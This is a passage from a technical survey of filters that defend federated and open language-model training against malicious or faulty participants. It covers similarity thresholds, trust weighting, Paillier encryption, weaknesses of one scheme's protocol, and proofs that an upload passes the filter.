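It is debatable how much such filters improve on training with the server's clean data alone. According to Zhao and Wan, the error of the distance filter, Zeno and Zeno++ grows in proportion to √(d/N), where d is the number of parameters and N the number of clean examples, and is not much better than the error from the clean data alone. In experiments, however, Xie and colleagues found that Zeno++ did much better than a model trained only on the server's 2,500 validation images, which did badly. The two results are compatible because Zhao and Wan's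 is a theoretical bound for any attack, while Xie and colleagues tested a few particular attacks.

### Where performance and similarity disagree

Larger steps and different data make the two kinds of test give different results. In the earlier medical model, the parameters for adults and children, a and c, should both be 1 and start at 0.1. Let the loss be (a − 1)² for an adult and (c − 1)² for a child. The initiator has data only on adults, so its update is (0.9, 0). The next table shows the cosine between each of four updates and the initiator's, and how much each update lowers the average loss on two possible test sets.

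| Participant's update | Cosine | Drop in loss, adults only | Drop in loss, half children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the initiator's: (0.9, 0) | 1 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Right direction, ten times too long: (9, 0) | 1 | −64.8 | −32.4 |
| Children's hospital: (0, 0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Helps adults, harms children: (0.9, −0.9) | 0.71 | 0.81 | −0.81 |

A performance test detects the update that is too long, which cosine similarity does not. It also shows that the children's hospital is useful, but only if the test set includes children. If the test set contains only adults, the test is no better than cosine similarity at judging the last two participants. A test measures performance only on the kinds of data it includes, so ordinary test data won't reveal a backdoor either.

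Models with very different parameters can also behave identically. Suppose a network has two hidden units, and its parameters are the incoming and outgoing weight of each. The networks (2, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 3) differ only in which unit has the nonzero weights, so they produce the same outputs, but the cosine similarity of their parameters is 0. Such a swap is unlikely within one round if the parties start from the same model, but it would matter more if they had trained separately for a long time.

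### Validators in open language-model training

Some recent projects to train language models let anyone with suitable hardware join without approval or identification. They filter mostly by performance tests, and they compare parameters for a different purpose than the initiator scheme does.

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called Gauntlet, which runs on the Bittensor blockchain and pays participants in tokens. A validator scores an update much as Zeno does, by how much the loss falls after a small step along the update. Because scores vary a lot from round to round and the validator has time to test only a few participants in each, it ranks those it tests and feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

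Participants can see and copy one another's updates, so a good loss score doesn't prove that a participant did any work. A similarity filter would give a perfect copy of the reference a perfect score. Gauntlet assigns each participant its own data for the round and tests the update on those data and on a random sample. An honest update should improve the model more on the assigned data. The validator records +1 when it does and −1 when it doesn't, and keeps a running average, which should stay near zero for a participant that ignores its assignment. A participant's overall score is this average multiplied by its rating.

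Gauntlet's parameter comparison checks that a participant *started* from the right model. Each one sends two values from every tensor (a block of parameters), and the validator computes

sync score = average of |validator's value − participant's value| / α

where α is the learning rate. Each round moves every parameter up or down by exactly α, so the score is roughly the number of steps by which the participant's model is out of date. Above 3, the participant fails the check. Every failure multiplies its running average by 0.75, so five in a row cut it to less than a quarter.

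The check matters because the loss tests assume a common starting point. In an earlier version, Lidin and colleagues let models drift apart somewhat, which made it hard to tell whether a difference in loss came from the update or from the drift. In a simulation, a participant three steps behind quickly began to score worse. The check won't stop a malicious participant that keeps a correct copy of the model but sends a harmful update.

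Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, averaging the updates from the 15 top-scoring participants in each round. The model did about as well on three standard tests as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. They acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may go undetected, and that a participant can send one harmful update before its score falls. To limit the damage, they rescale all updates to the same length before averaging.

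Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, then used Gauntlet in training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). This time they scaled updates relative to the median length. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, an older Meta model of similar size trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. The result shows that open participation can work at this scale, but how much the filter contributed is unknown because there was no comparison run without it.

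Gauntlet depends on the validator knowing the training data. It assigns participants portions of a shared public text collection, so the validator can test an update on the same examples the participant should have used. A hospital consortium could not use this check without revealing patients' records to the validator.

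## How the threshold decides what is aggregated

The server compares each participant's similarity score with the threshold. It can mistakenly accept a participant that harms the model or reject one that would have improved it. Raising the threshold makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common.

Suppose four reliable participants score 0.93, 0.88, 0.71 and 0.40, and two unreliable ones score 0.55 and 0.15. The reliable participant with 0.40 scores low because its data are unusual.

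| Threshold | Unreliable participants accepted | Reliable participants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 3 |

No threshold correctly separates the useful participants from the harmful ones among all six. A threshold of 0.3 admits both the harmful participant at 0.55 and the useful one at 0.40, while a threshold of 0.6 excludes both. The choice between these thresholds depends on whether the harmful participant would damage the model more than the useful one would improve it.

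### The values used in the initiator scheme

Edemacu and colleagues kept the threshold fixed for logistic regression and raised it during training for neural networks.

| Data | Model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Logistic regression | 0.05 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Logistic regression | 0.03 |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network | From 0.1 to 0.7, in steps of 0.1 every 100 rounds |
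| Small colour photographs | Neural network | From 0.05 to 0.95, in steps of 0.15 every 100 rounds |

The threshold rises during training because reliable participants' parameters become more similar as the model approaches convergence. A threshold that would have excluded good participants early on can then exclude bad ones while excluding few good ones. The paper does not explain how the threshold values were chosen.

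Raising the threshold also helps offset the rise in parameter scores as updates shrink, but even 0.95 may not be enough. If two parties' parameters move in opposite directions, at right angles to the starting vector, they still score above 0.95 when each moves by less than 16% of that vector's length.

Both schedules depend on the round number, not on how similar the participants have become. If the threshold rises faster than the similarity scores, the server starts to reject reliable participants. This could happen when participants train for longer between rounds and drift further apart. Edemacu and colleagues saw accuracy drop slightly when each participant trained for 50 epochs per round. They suggest that the parameters mixed badly, but the schedule may also have been too strict for such long local training.

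A rising threshold would not suit a filter that compares updates. *MUDGUARD* (2022) warns against using cosine similarity near convergence because by then even honest participants' updates point in different directions. Suppose two honest updates have a part of length s in common, and each also has a part of its own, of length n, at right angles to everything else. Their cosine similarity is

s² / (s² + n²)

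Early in training, when everyone still has a lot to learn, s might be 2 and n might be 1, which gives a cosine of 0.8. Later, s might fall to 0.5 while the noise n stays at 1, and the cosine drops to 0.2. A filter on updates may therefore need a threshold that falls during training, or one that is low from the start.

### What a threshold lets through

Any vector can be split into a part parallel to the reference and a part perpendicular to it. If the vector has length 1 and score S, these parts have lengths S and √(1 − S²). A vector that passes a threshold of T can therefore have a perpendicular part almost as long as √(1 − T²).

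| Threshold | Largest angle from the reference | Longest sideways part | Lowest cosine between two accepted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87° | 0.999 | −0.995 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 0.71 | −0.02 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.8 |

At a threshold of 0.05, an accepted vector's component perpendicular to the reference can be 20 times as long as its component along the reference. Two accepted vectors on opposite sides of the reference can point in nearly opposite directions. In *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?*, Wang, Hu and Zou (2023) make the general point that models with the same similarity score can have very different parameters.

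A threshold as low as 0.05 can be useful because random vectors with many entries are almost perpendicular to any given vector. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√d. Logistic regression on handwritten digits has 7,850 parameters (784 pixels times ten digits, plus ten constants), so the typical cosine is 0.011, and a random vector's cosine would exceed 0.05 only about once in 200,000 tries. For the colour photographs, with 30,730 parameters, the typical cosine is 0.006, and the threshold of 0.03 is five times that.

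Both thresholds therefore reject pure noise but accept vectors almost perpendicular to the initiator's. But a participant that trains on noisy data doesn't send pure noise, because its vector still contains the global parameters.

The threshold also limits the direction of the average. If T is zero or more and every accepted vector scores above T, their average does too, even if most of the accepted participants are malicious. Each vector's component along the reference is more than T times its length, and these components add up, while the sum of the vectors is never longer than their combined lengths. The new global model is therefore always within about 18 degrees of the initiator's at a threshold of 0.95, but is only guaranteed to be within about 87 degrees at 0.05.

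This guarantee does not cover length, so a very long vector that passes can still dominate a plain average.

### Weighting by similarity

FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues, sets the threshold at zero. It reduces the influence of doubtful updates by giving them less weight and limits long ones by rescaling them. In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. It trains on the root dataset to get its own update, g₀, and computes the cosine between g₀ and each participant's update.
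2. It gives each participant a trust score equal to that cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative.
3. It rescales every participant's update to the length of g₀.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score and dividing by the sum of the trust scores.

The server then multiplies the result by a learning rate and adds it to the global parameters.

The third step shortens long updates and also lengthens short ones. Cao and colleagues expect short updates to come mostly from honest participants, so lengthening them reduces the relative influence of malicious participants. The server leaves its own update out of the average. That update would always have the maximum trust score of 1, even though it comes from a small dataset that may not represent the participants' data. In the initiator scheme, by contrast, the aggregate always includes the initiator's parameters.

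To compare the rules, suppose the reference update is (5, 0) and four participants send these updates:

| Participant | Update | Length | Cosine with (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.8 |
| B | (0.6, −0.8) | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | (14, 48) | 50 | 0.28 |
| D | (−3, −4) | 5 | −0.6 |

A hard threshold, followed by a plain average that includes the reference, gives very different results depending on its value:

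| Rule | Accepted | Combined update |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.05 | A, B and C | (5.9, 12.55) |
| Threshold of 0.5 | A and B | (3.2, 0.73) |
| FLTrust | A, B and C, with weights of 47.6%, 35.7% and 16.7% | (3.21, 0.80) |

With a threshold of 0.05, C's long update dominates the average. FLTrust also accepts C, but shortens its update from length 50 to length 5 and gives it a sixth of the weight. The result is close to the one with a threshold of 0.5, but nobody had to choose a threshold for these vectors.

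The cut-off at zero lets through half of all random vectors, but in a large model their cosines are so small that they get almost no weight. This holds only if honest participants score much higher, because the weights are relative. If the only participant above zero has a cosine of 0.01, it gets all the weight. If no participant is above zero, the formula divides by zero, and the server needs a separate rule for that round.

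A cut-off at zero can also exclude honest participants, as it did in the tests by Yan and colleagues.

### Limits on distance and length

A single limit on distance can control direction and length together. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, describe a method called BALANCE for networks without a server, in which each participant uses its own model as the reference. With the settings in their experiments, a participant with parameters w accepts a neighbour's parameters v if

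|w − v| ≤ 0.3 × e^(−t/R) × |w|

where t is the current round and R is the total number of rounds. The participant averages the models it accepts and moves halfway from its own model to that average. The allowed distance falls from 30% of the length of w at the start to 11% at the end. The reason is the same as for the rising threshold of Edemacu and colleagues: honest models become more alike as training converges.

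If a vector's distance from the reference is at most 30% of the reference's length, its cosine similarity to the reference is at least √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.95, and its length is between 70% and 130% of the reference's. At 11%, the cosine similarity must be at least 0.994. So even the loosest limit is about as strict on direction as the highest threshold in the initiator scheme.

The shared starting point is still a problem in BALANCE. It cancels out of the distance, but it makes w longer, which loosens the limit. In the earlier example of (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5), the two updates are exactly opposite, but the models are only 1 apart. The limit falls from 3.0 in the first round to 1.1 in the last, so each participant accepts the other in every round.

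Fang and colleagues proved a bound on each honest participant's final loss. One term is proportional to the initial tolerance, here 0.3, so a stricter filter gives a better guarantee. But the proof assumes that all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution. Under that assumption, rejecting an honest neighbour does little harm, because its data resemble the other participants' data. The bound doesn't measure the harm of rejecting a neighbour whose data are different.

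Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning*, deal with different data by giving each participant its own reference. In their method, DiverseFL, every participant sends a sample of its data, 1% or 3% in the experiments, before training starts. The sample goes to a secure enclave on the server, a part of the processor whose contents the server's operator cannot read. In each round, the enclave trains on the sample to produce a guiding update r. It accepts the participant's own update z if it passes two tests:

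- Direction: r·z > 0
- Length: 0.5 < |z| / |r| < 2

The enclave then averages the accepted updates with equal weight. A children's hospital can pass because the enclave compares its update with one from the hospital's own patients. The method depends on participants sending honest samples, since a poisoned sample would produce a poisoned guide. Prakash and colleagues assume that participants are honest but have unreliable hardware or software.

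If all four participants in the example had (5, 0) as their guiding update, only A would pass. B's update is too short, C's is too long and D's points the wrong way. FLTrust would lengthen B's update instead of rejecting it.

Prakash and colleagues also show that a nearly perfect filter cannot make up for missing data. They sorted photographs by class before dividing them among 23 participants, so each held only one or two of the ten classes. With five faulty participants, DiverseFL reached 80.8% accuracy, against 81.0% for an ideal filter that removed exactly the faulty ones. With 17 faulty participants, both reached only 28.5%, probably because the remaining six together held too few of the classes.

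### A threshold that depends on length

Grad-BANT, from October 2026, requires longer vectors to point more nearly in the reference's direction. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, have the server compute a gradient g₀ on trusted data and accept a participant's gradient u only if

g₀·u > (Lγ/2) × |u|²

Here γ is the step size and L limits how quickly the gradient of the trusted loss can change as the parameters change. The condition comes from a standard result in optimisation: a step of size γ against u lowers the trusted loss by at least

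γ(g₀·u) − (Lγ²/2) × |u|²

This is positive exactly when u passes the test, so any accepted gradient would reduce the loss on the trusted data if the server used it alone. Zeno estimates this drop by running the model on a few examples, whereas Grad-BANT uses only the vectors and the constant L.

Dividing both sides by the two lengths turns the test into a threshold on the cosine:

cos(g₀, u) > (Lγ/2) × |u| / |g₀|

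With Lγ = 0.2, a gradient as long as the reference needs a cosine above 0.1, and one five times as long needs a cosine above 0.5. A gradient ten times as long cannot pass, whatever its direction. If the vectors in the example are gradients, the server rejects C for being too long and D for pointing the wrong way.

The server weights each accepted gradient by its margin, the amount by which the left side of the first inequality exceeds the right. A's margin is 17.5 and B's is 2.9, so in a single round A gets 86% of the weight and the combined gradient is (3.52, 2.46). Short gradients therefore have little influence, the opposite of how FLTrust treats them. To avoid sudden changes, the server can blend these weights with those from earlier rounds. If no participant passes, the server leaves the model unchanged.

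The similarity test uses only dot products and lengths, so participants can send randomly compressed gradients that approximately preserve both. In most of the experiments, the compressed gradients were half the original size.

Instead of a threshold, someone has to choose L, whose true value is usually unknown for a neural network. Setting L too high rejects useful long gradients, and setting it too low lets harmful ones through. Shestakov and colleagues tuned the settings of every method by grid search, which means trying many combinations and keeping the best.

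Ten participants trained an image classifier together, and its accuracy depended heavily on the attack. Accuracy was 91% with no attack, 86% when six participants trained on wrong labels, and 83% when seven sent gradients opposed to the honest average. It fell to 62% when four sent random vectors and 54% when six sent the honest average with a small shift. The best competing method reached 90% in both of the last two cases. A slightly shifted average still points in nearly the right direction, so a test of alignment can't easily detect the shift.

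### Correcting updates instead of rejecting them

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, do not reject anyone. In their method, BR-DRAG, the server computes a reference update r from a root dataset, as in FLTrust. It then replaces each participant's update g with a mixture of g and r:

corrected update = (1 − λ) × (|r| / |g|) × g + λ × r

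λ = c × (1 − cos(g, r))

The factor |r| / |g| rescales every update to the reference's length, and λ sets how much of the reference to mix in. With c = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, an update in the same direction as the reference keeps its direction. An update at right angles becomes an equal mix of the rescaled update and the reference, and the server completely replaces an update in the opposite direction with the reference. The server then averages the corrected updates with equal weight.

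| Participant | λ | Corrected update |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | (4.1, 2.7) |
| B | 0.2 | (3.4, −3.2) |
| C | 0.36 | (2.7, 3.07) |
| D | 0.8 | (3.4, −0.8) |

The average is (3.40, 0.44). With c = 0.5, every corrected update must be within 49 degrees of the reference, and so must the average. A hard threshold would have to be about 0.66 to guarantee the same limit.

Xiao and colleagues argue that BR-DRAG treats unusual but honest participants better than FLTrust does. FLTrust discards an update whose cosine similarity to the reference is negative, while BR-DRAG keeps part of it unless it points exactly opposite to the reference. But this also gives the reference more influence, because the more unusual an update is, the more of it the server replaces with the direction computed from the root dataset.

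In the experiments, 40 participants trained image classifiers, with ten taking part in each round, and the server had a root dataset of 3,000 checked images. When 30% of participants sent reversed updates, BR-DRAG's accuracy was 13.4 and 9.8 percentage points higher than FLTrust's at the two levels of data heterogeneity tested. BR-DRAG still learned when 60% of participants were malicious. Accuracy fell when the root dataset was smaller, contained corrupted images or lacked three of the classes.

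The comparison with FLTrust is unreliable because Xiao and colleagues' formula for it differs from Cao and colleagues' original. The original keeps each update's direction and changes its length, whereas Xiao and colleagues' formula keeps the length and replaces the direction with the reference's. BR-DRAG also did better in a further test, where Xiao and colleagues put FLTrust's trust scores into their own method with the correct direction and length. But this version divides by the number of participants instead of the sum of the trust scores, which makes the steps smaller. In the example it would give (1.35, 0.34), less than half of FLTrust's actual (3.21, 0.80). BR-DRAG's advantage could therefore come partly from taking larger steps.

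### How to choose a threshold

The most direct way to calibrate a threshold is to run a trial in which it is known which participants are reliable. Prakash and colleagues did this for DiverseFL with 23 participants, five of whom trained on wrong labels. Over 1,000 rounds, the ten normal participants whose results they plotted always passed the direction test, and their length ratios stayed close to 1. The three faulty participants they plotted had a positive dot product in only one, one and three rounds. This clear gap made the limits easy to choose, and they used the same limits in all their other experiments. Such a trial is informative only if later faults resemble those in the trial.

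An initiator could run a similar trial by itself. It could split its data into parts, corrupt some of them, train a copy of the global model on each part and score the copies against a model trained on other clean data. If 5% of the clean copies scored below 0.6, a threshold of 0.6 would reject roughly 5% of participants with the same kind of data. The corrupted copies would show how many unreliable participants the threshold would accept, at least for the faults the initiator thought to test.

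The parts would have to be about as large as the participants' datasets. Smaller parts give noisier models and lower scores, so the resulting threshold would be too lenient. An initiator with little data may not be able to make many parts that large. The initiator would also have to repeat the trial during training, since typical scores change.

Theory can show which information is missing. In one of the cases covered by Xiao and colleagues' convergence proof, the right value of c is

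c = w / (w − x)

where w is the malicious share of the participants in a round and x is the sum of the malicious participants' cosines divided by the number of all participants in the round. If every malicious update is exactly opposite to the reference, x = −w and c = 0.5. If they are at right angles to it, x = 0 and c = 1. The server would have to know which participants were malicious to calculate c.

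The best threshold depends on how often participants are wrongly included or excluded and on how much harm each mistake does, which can differ. One could estimate this harm by averaging the parameters with and without a doubtful participant and testing both models on held-out data. In the initiator scheme, the server cannot read the models. The initiator can decrypt and test them, but only on the kinds of data it holds.

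## Computing similarity on encrypted parameters

Filtering participants requires comparing their individual parameters, which they want to keep private. In *GISKARD*, Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) describe filtering and privacy as "fundamentally in tension". Participants could add random noise to their updates before sending them, but noise spreads honest updates further apart and makes harmful ones harder to spot. Encryption keeps the numbers exact, but sorting and comparing encrypted numbers is slow. Edemacu and colleagues use a type of encryption that allows limited arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and have the participants do the rest of the work.

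### Adding numbers without reading them

The Paillier scheme is additively homomorphic, which means that someone without the private key can add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known constants. Its public key consists of n, the product of two large primes, and a second number, g. To encrypt a whole number m, one picks a random number r and computes the ciphertext

c = gᵐ × rⁿ mod n²

where "mod n²" means the remainder after division by n².

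The primes 3 and 5 are enough to show the arithmetic. They give n = 15 and n² = 225, and g can be 16. Encrypting 3 with r = 2 gives 53, and encrypting 4 with r = 4 gives 214. Multiplying the ciphertexts adds the hidden numbers. The product, 53 × 214 = 11,342, leaves a remainder of 92 when divided by 225.

The private key, λ, is the smallest positive number divisible by each prime minus one. Here those values are 2 and 4, so λ = 4. To decrypt 92, the key holder raises it to the power 4 and divides by n², which leaves a remainder of 196. Subtracting 1 and dividing by n gives 13. The same steps applied to g give 4. The hidden number must leave a remainder of 13 when multiplied by 4 and divided by 15, so it is 7, the sum of 3 and 4.

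This works because the hidden numbers are exponents, and g³ × g⁴ = g⁷. Raising a ciphertext to a power therefore multiplies the hidden number by that power. For example, squaring 53 leaves a remainder of 109, which decrypts to 6. The random r gives the same number a different ciphertext each time (with r = 4, the number 3 becomes 154), so nobody can read a ciphertext by encrypting guesses and looking for a match.

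Edemacu and colleagues write the rule for sums as E(M₁) + E(M₂) = E(M₁ + M₂), where E means encryption. That is misleading, because the server has to multiply the ciphertexts. Adding the ciphertexts 53 and 214 would leave 42, which isn't a valid ciphertext. Wang, Polato and colleagues (2024) give the rule as a product in *PriVeriFL*.

Paillier also works only on whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, while parameters are fractions and may be negative. The usual solution is to multiply by a fixed scale and round, so 0.8 becomes 800, and to count negative numbers back from n, so −3 becomes 12 in the example. Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales, so 800 × 600 = 480,000 stands for 0.48 at a scale of a million. To compute the average, Edemacu and colleagues raise the encrypted total to the power 1/(P + 1), but an exponent has to be a whole number. The server could encode the fraction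 as a scaled whole number, or the parties could divide after decrypting.

Paillier encryption cannot multiply two encrypted numbers or check whether an encrypted number exceeds a threshold. Cosine similarity requires multiplying the entries of two vectors, so with Paillier, whoever computes it must know one of the vectors. Fully homomorphic encryption can do both operations, but *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is often at least 85 times slower.

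### Who computes what

In the initiator scheme, that is the participant. The initiator and all participants share one private key, which the server does not have. In the earlier example, the initiator had parameters (0.8, 0.6) and participant A had (0.6, 0.8). Their score is computed like this:

1. The initiator encrypts its parameters. It also scales them to length 1 and encrypts the result as the reference. (Here the length is already 1, so the two vectors are the same.) It sends both to the server.
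2. The server chooses a secret number l, say 7, and raises every ciphertext in the reference to that power. The contents become (5.6, 4.2). It sends this encrypted vector to the participants.
3. A scales its own parameters to length 1, raises each ciphertext to the power of its own matching entry, and multiplies the results together. The product contains 5.6 × 0.6 + 4.2 × 0.8 = 6.72.
4. A decrypts this number and sends it to the server along with its encrypted parameters.
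5. The server divides 6.72 by 7 and gets the score, 0.96. If the score is above the threshold, it adds A's encrypted parameters to the initiator's.

The server therefore learns every participant's score without seeing any parameters. The secret number hides the initiator's parameters from the participants, who have the key and could otherwise decrypt them.

### Gaps in the protection

The algorithm does not reliably stop participants from uploading false parameters or learning other people's data. The weaknesses below were deduced from the published steps, not observed in actual attacks.

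The participant reports its own score, and nothing connects that score to the parameters it uploads. A malicious participant can train a model honestly, compute its score, and then upload different, harmful parameters. The server can't detect the switch because it can't read the upload. Preventing this would require the participant to prove that the score matches the encrypted parameters, or someone else to compute the score.

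A can also recover the secret number l. Decrypting the vector from step 2 gives (5.6, 4.2). The reference had length 1, so this vector's length, √(5.6² + 4.2²) = 7, must be l. Dividing by 7 gives the initiator's direction, (0.8, 0.6). The server may choose a negative l, but A can usually find the sign by checking which of the two opposite directions is closer to its own honest model. A can then report any score it wants. To claim 0.99, it sends 0.99 × 7 = 6.93.

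A malicious participant learns everything about the initiator's parameter vector from the scoring except its length, although Edemacu and colleagues state as a theorem that it learns nothing. Hiding the length does not hide the proportions between entries, because multiplying every entry by the same number leaves them unchanged. The server cannot use a different number for each entry, because it could not then divide them out of the sum. The scheme lacks the safeguard of a key that no participant can use alone.

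The average can also reveal a participant's exact parameters. In the example, the server accepted only A, so the new global model was (0.7, 0.7). The initiator can double this and subtract its own parameters:

2 × (0.7, 0.7) − (0.8, 0.6) = (0.6, 0.8)

If the server accepts only one participant, A, then A and the initiator can each work out the other's parameters from the global model and their own. If the server accepts nobody, the global model is the initiator's parameter vector, and everyone can read it. With more accepted participants, the initiator learns only the sum of their parameters, unless all but one of them share theirs with it. A strict threshold makes small groups more likely, so the scheme needs a minimum group size or some noise in the average.

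Because the key is shared, security also depends on the assumption that the server colludes with nobody. A single participant that obtains the server's ciphertexts can decrypt everyone's parameters. Wang and colleagues point out this danger in the simpler of their two designs, which also uses a shared key. Their second design splits the key so that decryption requires a minimum number of participants, for example 20 of 120. The server and 19 participants together then cannot read another participant's upload. With those numbers, decrypting a million parameters takes 858 seconds on one processor thread, compared with 21 seconds with a shared key.

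### Whether parameters reveal the data

Edemacu and colleagues have participants upload parameters instead of gradients, on the grounds that parameters reveal no information about the training data. They cite a proof in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Weight Transmission* by Phong and Phuong (2018), but that proof supports a much weaker claim.

In Phong and Phuong's system, a model passes from one party to the next. An attacker may know a party's starting and final parameters, which differ by the sum of all the training steps in between. The theorem is that the attacker can't recover any data "unless they solve a nonlinear equation", but it doesn't prove that the equation is hard to solve.

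Phong and Phuong expect recovering the training data to be hard because there are more unknowns than equations. In their diabetes experiment, for example, each party has at least 30 patient records and there are 20 rounds. But each round gives one equation for each of the network's 37,505 parameters, so 20 rounds give 750,100 equations. Thirty records, each with eight measurements and a label, contain only 270 unknowns. Many of the equations may be redundant, but the count doesn't rule out recovery. Phong and Phuong also acknowledge that parameters may leak some information and suggest precautions such as adding noise.

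In the simplest case, the changes to a model's parameters reveal the training data exactly. A neuron in the first layer of a standard network multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. One training step on one example changes the weights by some number times the input, and the bias by that same number. *Fidel* (2021) therefore recovers the example by dividing the weight changes by the bias change. If the weights change by (0.02, 0.09) and the bias by 0.1, the input was (0.2, 0.9).

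With several examples in a batch, the same division usually gives a weighted average of them. An attacker can still recover an example exactly if it is the only one that activates a particular neuron. *ARES* (2026) describes an attack that works on realistic batch sizes without altering the network's design, but the attacker has to interfere with training, not just observe it.

Many local steps make the attacker's task harder but not impossible. *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* (2021) divides the total parameter change by the learning rate and the number of steps to approximate a gradient, then searches for images that would produce it. This still recovered images and labels. *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)* (2023) looks between the initial and final parameters for a model whose gradient would point in the direction of the whole update. A dishonest server can do more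 by manipulating the model it sends out, and *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021) found that its attack of this kind worked equally well when participants trained for several rounds before uploading. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) also lists attacks that recover text or combine leaks from several rounds.

In the initiator scheme, the server sees only ciphertexts, so it can't use these attacks. The parties with the key normally see averages that mix many participants' changes. A participant is most exposed when the server accepts it alone, because the initiator then knows its parameters before and after training. The initiator probably also knows the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, which an attacker needs to imitate the training, according to *Approximate and Weighted Data Reconstruction Attack in Federated Learning*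 (2023). A participant that takes about 390 steps on 10,000 images, as in Edemacu and colleagues' experiment on digits, is much harder to attack than one that takes a few steps on a handful of records.

Even a finished model can reveal something about its training data, and encryption doesn't prevent this because every participant can read the global model. Wang and colleagues trained a small face-recognition network on seven photographs of each of 40 people. They then repeatedly adjusted a random image until the network assigned it to a chosen person, which produced a recognisable face.

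### How long encryption takes

Edemacu and colleagues used a 1,024-bit key, which makes n about 309 digits long, and timed the scoring on a desktop computer. The parameter counts below follow from the model sizes.

| Model and data | Parameters | Initiator | Participant | Server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 7,850 | 3.14 s | 2.36 s | 0.19 s |
| Logistic regression, colour photographs | 30,730 | 3.14 s | 2.38 s | 0.19 s |
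| Neural network, handwritten digits | 55,050 | 8.33 s | 6.98 s | 0.63 s |
| Neural network, colour photographs | 206,282 | 8.86 s | 7.52 s | 0.65 s |

The initiator takes longest because it has to encrypt every entry of the reference. Its time should therefore grow with the number of parameters. The models for photographs have almost four times as many parameters as those for digits, yet the initiator's time barely changes. The time per parameter falls from 0.40 milliseconds in the first row to 0.04 in the last. Edemacu and colleagues don't explain this, so the figures are a poor guide to how long larger models would take.

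Wang and colleagues used the same software library to encrypt a million numbers with a 2,048-bit key, which they give as the minimum secure length. This took 8,318 seconds (about two hours and 19 minutes) on one thread and 1,194 seconds on 16. With a key of that length, encrypting the reference for the largest model in the table would take about three and a half minutes on one thread, or half a minute on 16, rather than nine seconds. Halving the key length makes encryption roughly eight times faster. Encryption also increased the size of the million numbers from 3.8 to 493 megabytes.

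PriVeriFL reduces the encryption time to 73 seconds on one thread and the data sent to 8.1 megabytes by packing many short numbers into each ciphertext and using Paillier only for the first two decimal places of each parameter. The server can read the remaining digits. Wang and colleagues justify this with experiments in which setting the third to eighth decimal places to zero hardly affected their attacks, but removing the first two as well made the attacks fail.

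However, those attacks used the model's predictions, not the changes made during training. If a parameter moves from 0.07327445 to 0.07412345, the server can read every digit that changed. The server chose the initial model, so in the first round it knows the starting value and can calculate the change. It could then try the attacks on updates described above.

The initiator scheme could pack the parameters that parties upload for averaging, but it couldn't pack the reference this way, because a participant has to multiply each entry of the reference by a different constant. Raising a packed ciphertext to a power multiplies all its contents by the same constant.

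### Proving that an upload passes

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a hidden value is true without revealing anything else about the value. It can provide the missing evidence that a participant's score was computed from the parameters it uploaded.

In ByzSFL, each participant computes its own FLTrust weight (the cosine similarity between its update and the reference, or zero if that is negative). It encrypts its update and proves that the weight was computed from that same update. Fan and colleagues report that ByzSFL is about 100 times faster than earlier secure methods. Participants need the reference to compute their weights, so this method would reveal the initiator's vector to them.

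*Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) describes the closest match to the initiator's score. A participant proves the cosine similarity between its whole model and a benchmark model, and the server uses the score to decide which models to include. The method relies on the same assumption as Edemacu and colleagues, that a more similar model is better.

Cosines involve square roots and division, which are awkward to prove things about. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) avoids them by working with the squared cosine. For an upload x, a public reference y and a threshold T, the test becomes

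(x·y)² ≥ T² × |x|² × |y|²

The participant proves that the left side minus the right is not negative. A complete test also has to check that x·y is positive, because cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 have the same square. The proof applies to the same ciphertext that the server later adds up, so a participant cannot complete the proof with one vector and upload another. The participant can also use this method to prove that the uploaded vector's length is within a limit.

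Some systems check only the size of an upload. *Armadillo* (2025) has participants prove that no entry of their vector is too large. This stops a single very large upload from dominating the average, but does not restrict the upload's direction. An approximate version of the proof takes little computation. It always accepts vectors below one limit and almost always rejects those above a higher one, but it guarantees nothing in between, so *Armadillo* does not rely on it alone.

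The server may also cheat. In the initiator scheme, it could ignore the threshold or leave out an accepted participant, and the others would have no proof. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) has the server prove that it computed the scores, applied the threshold and formed the average correctly. Participants first publish commitments, which fix their parameters without revealing them, so the server can't substitute others later. The public proofs don't reveal how many participants failed, so attackers learn less about how close they can go to the threshold.

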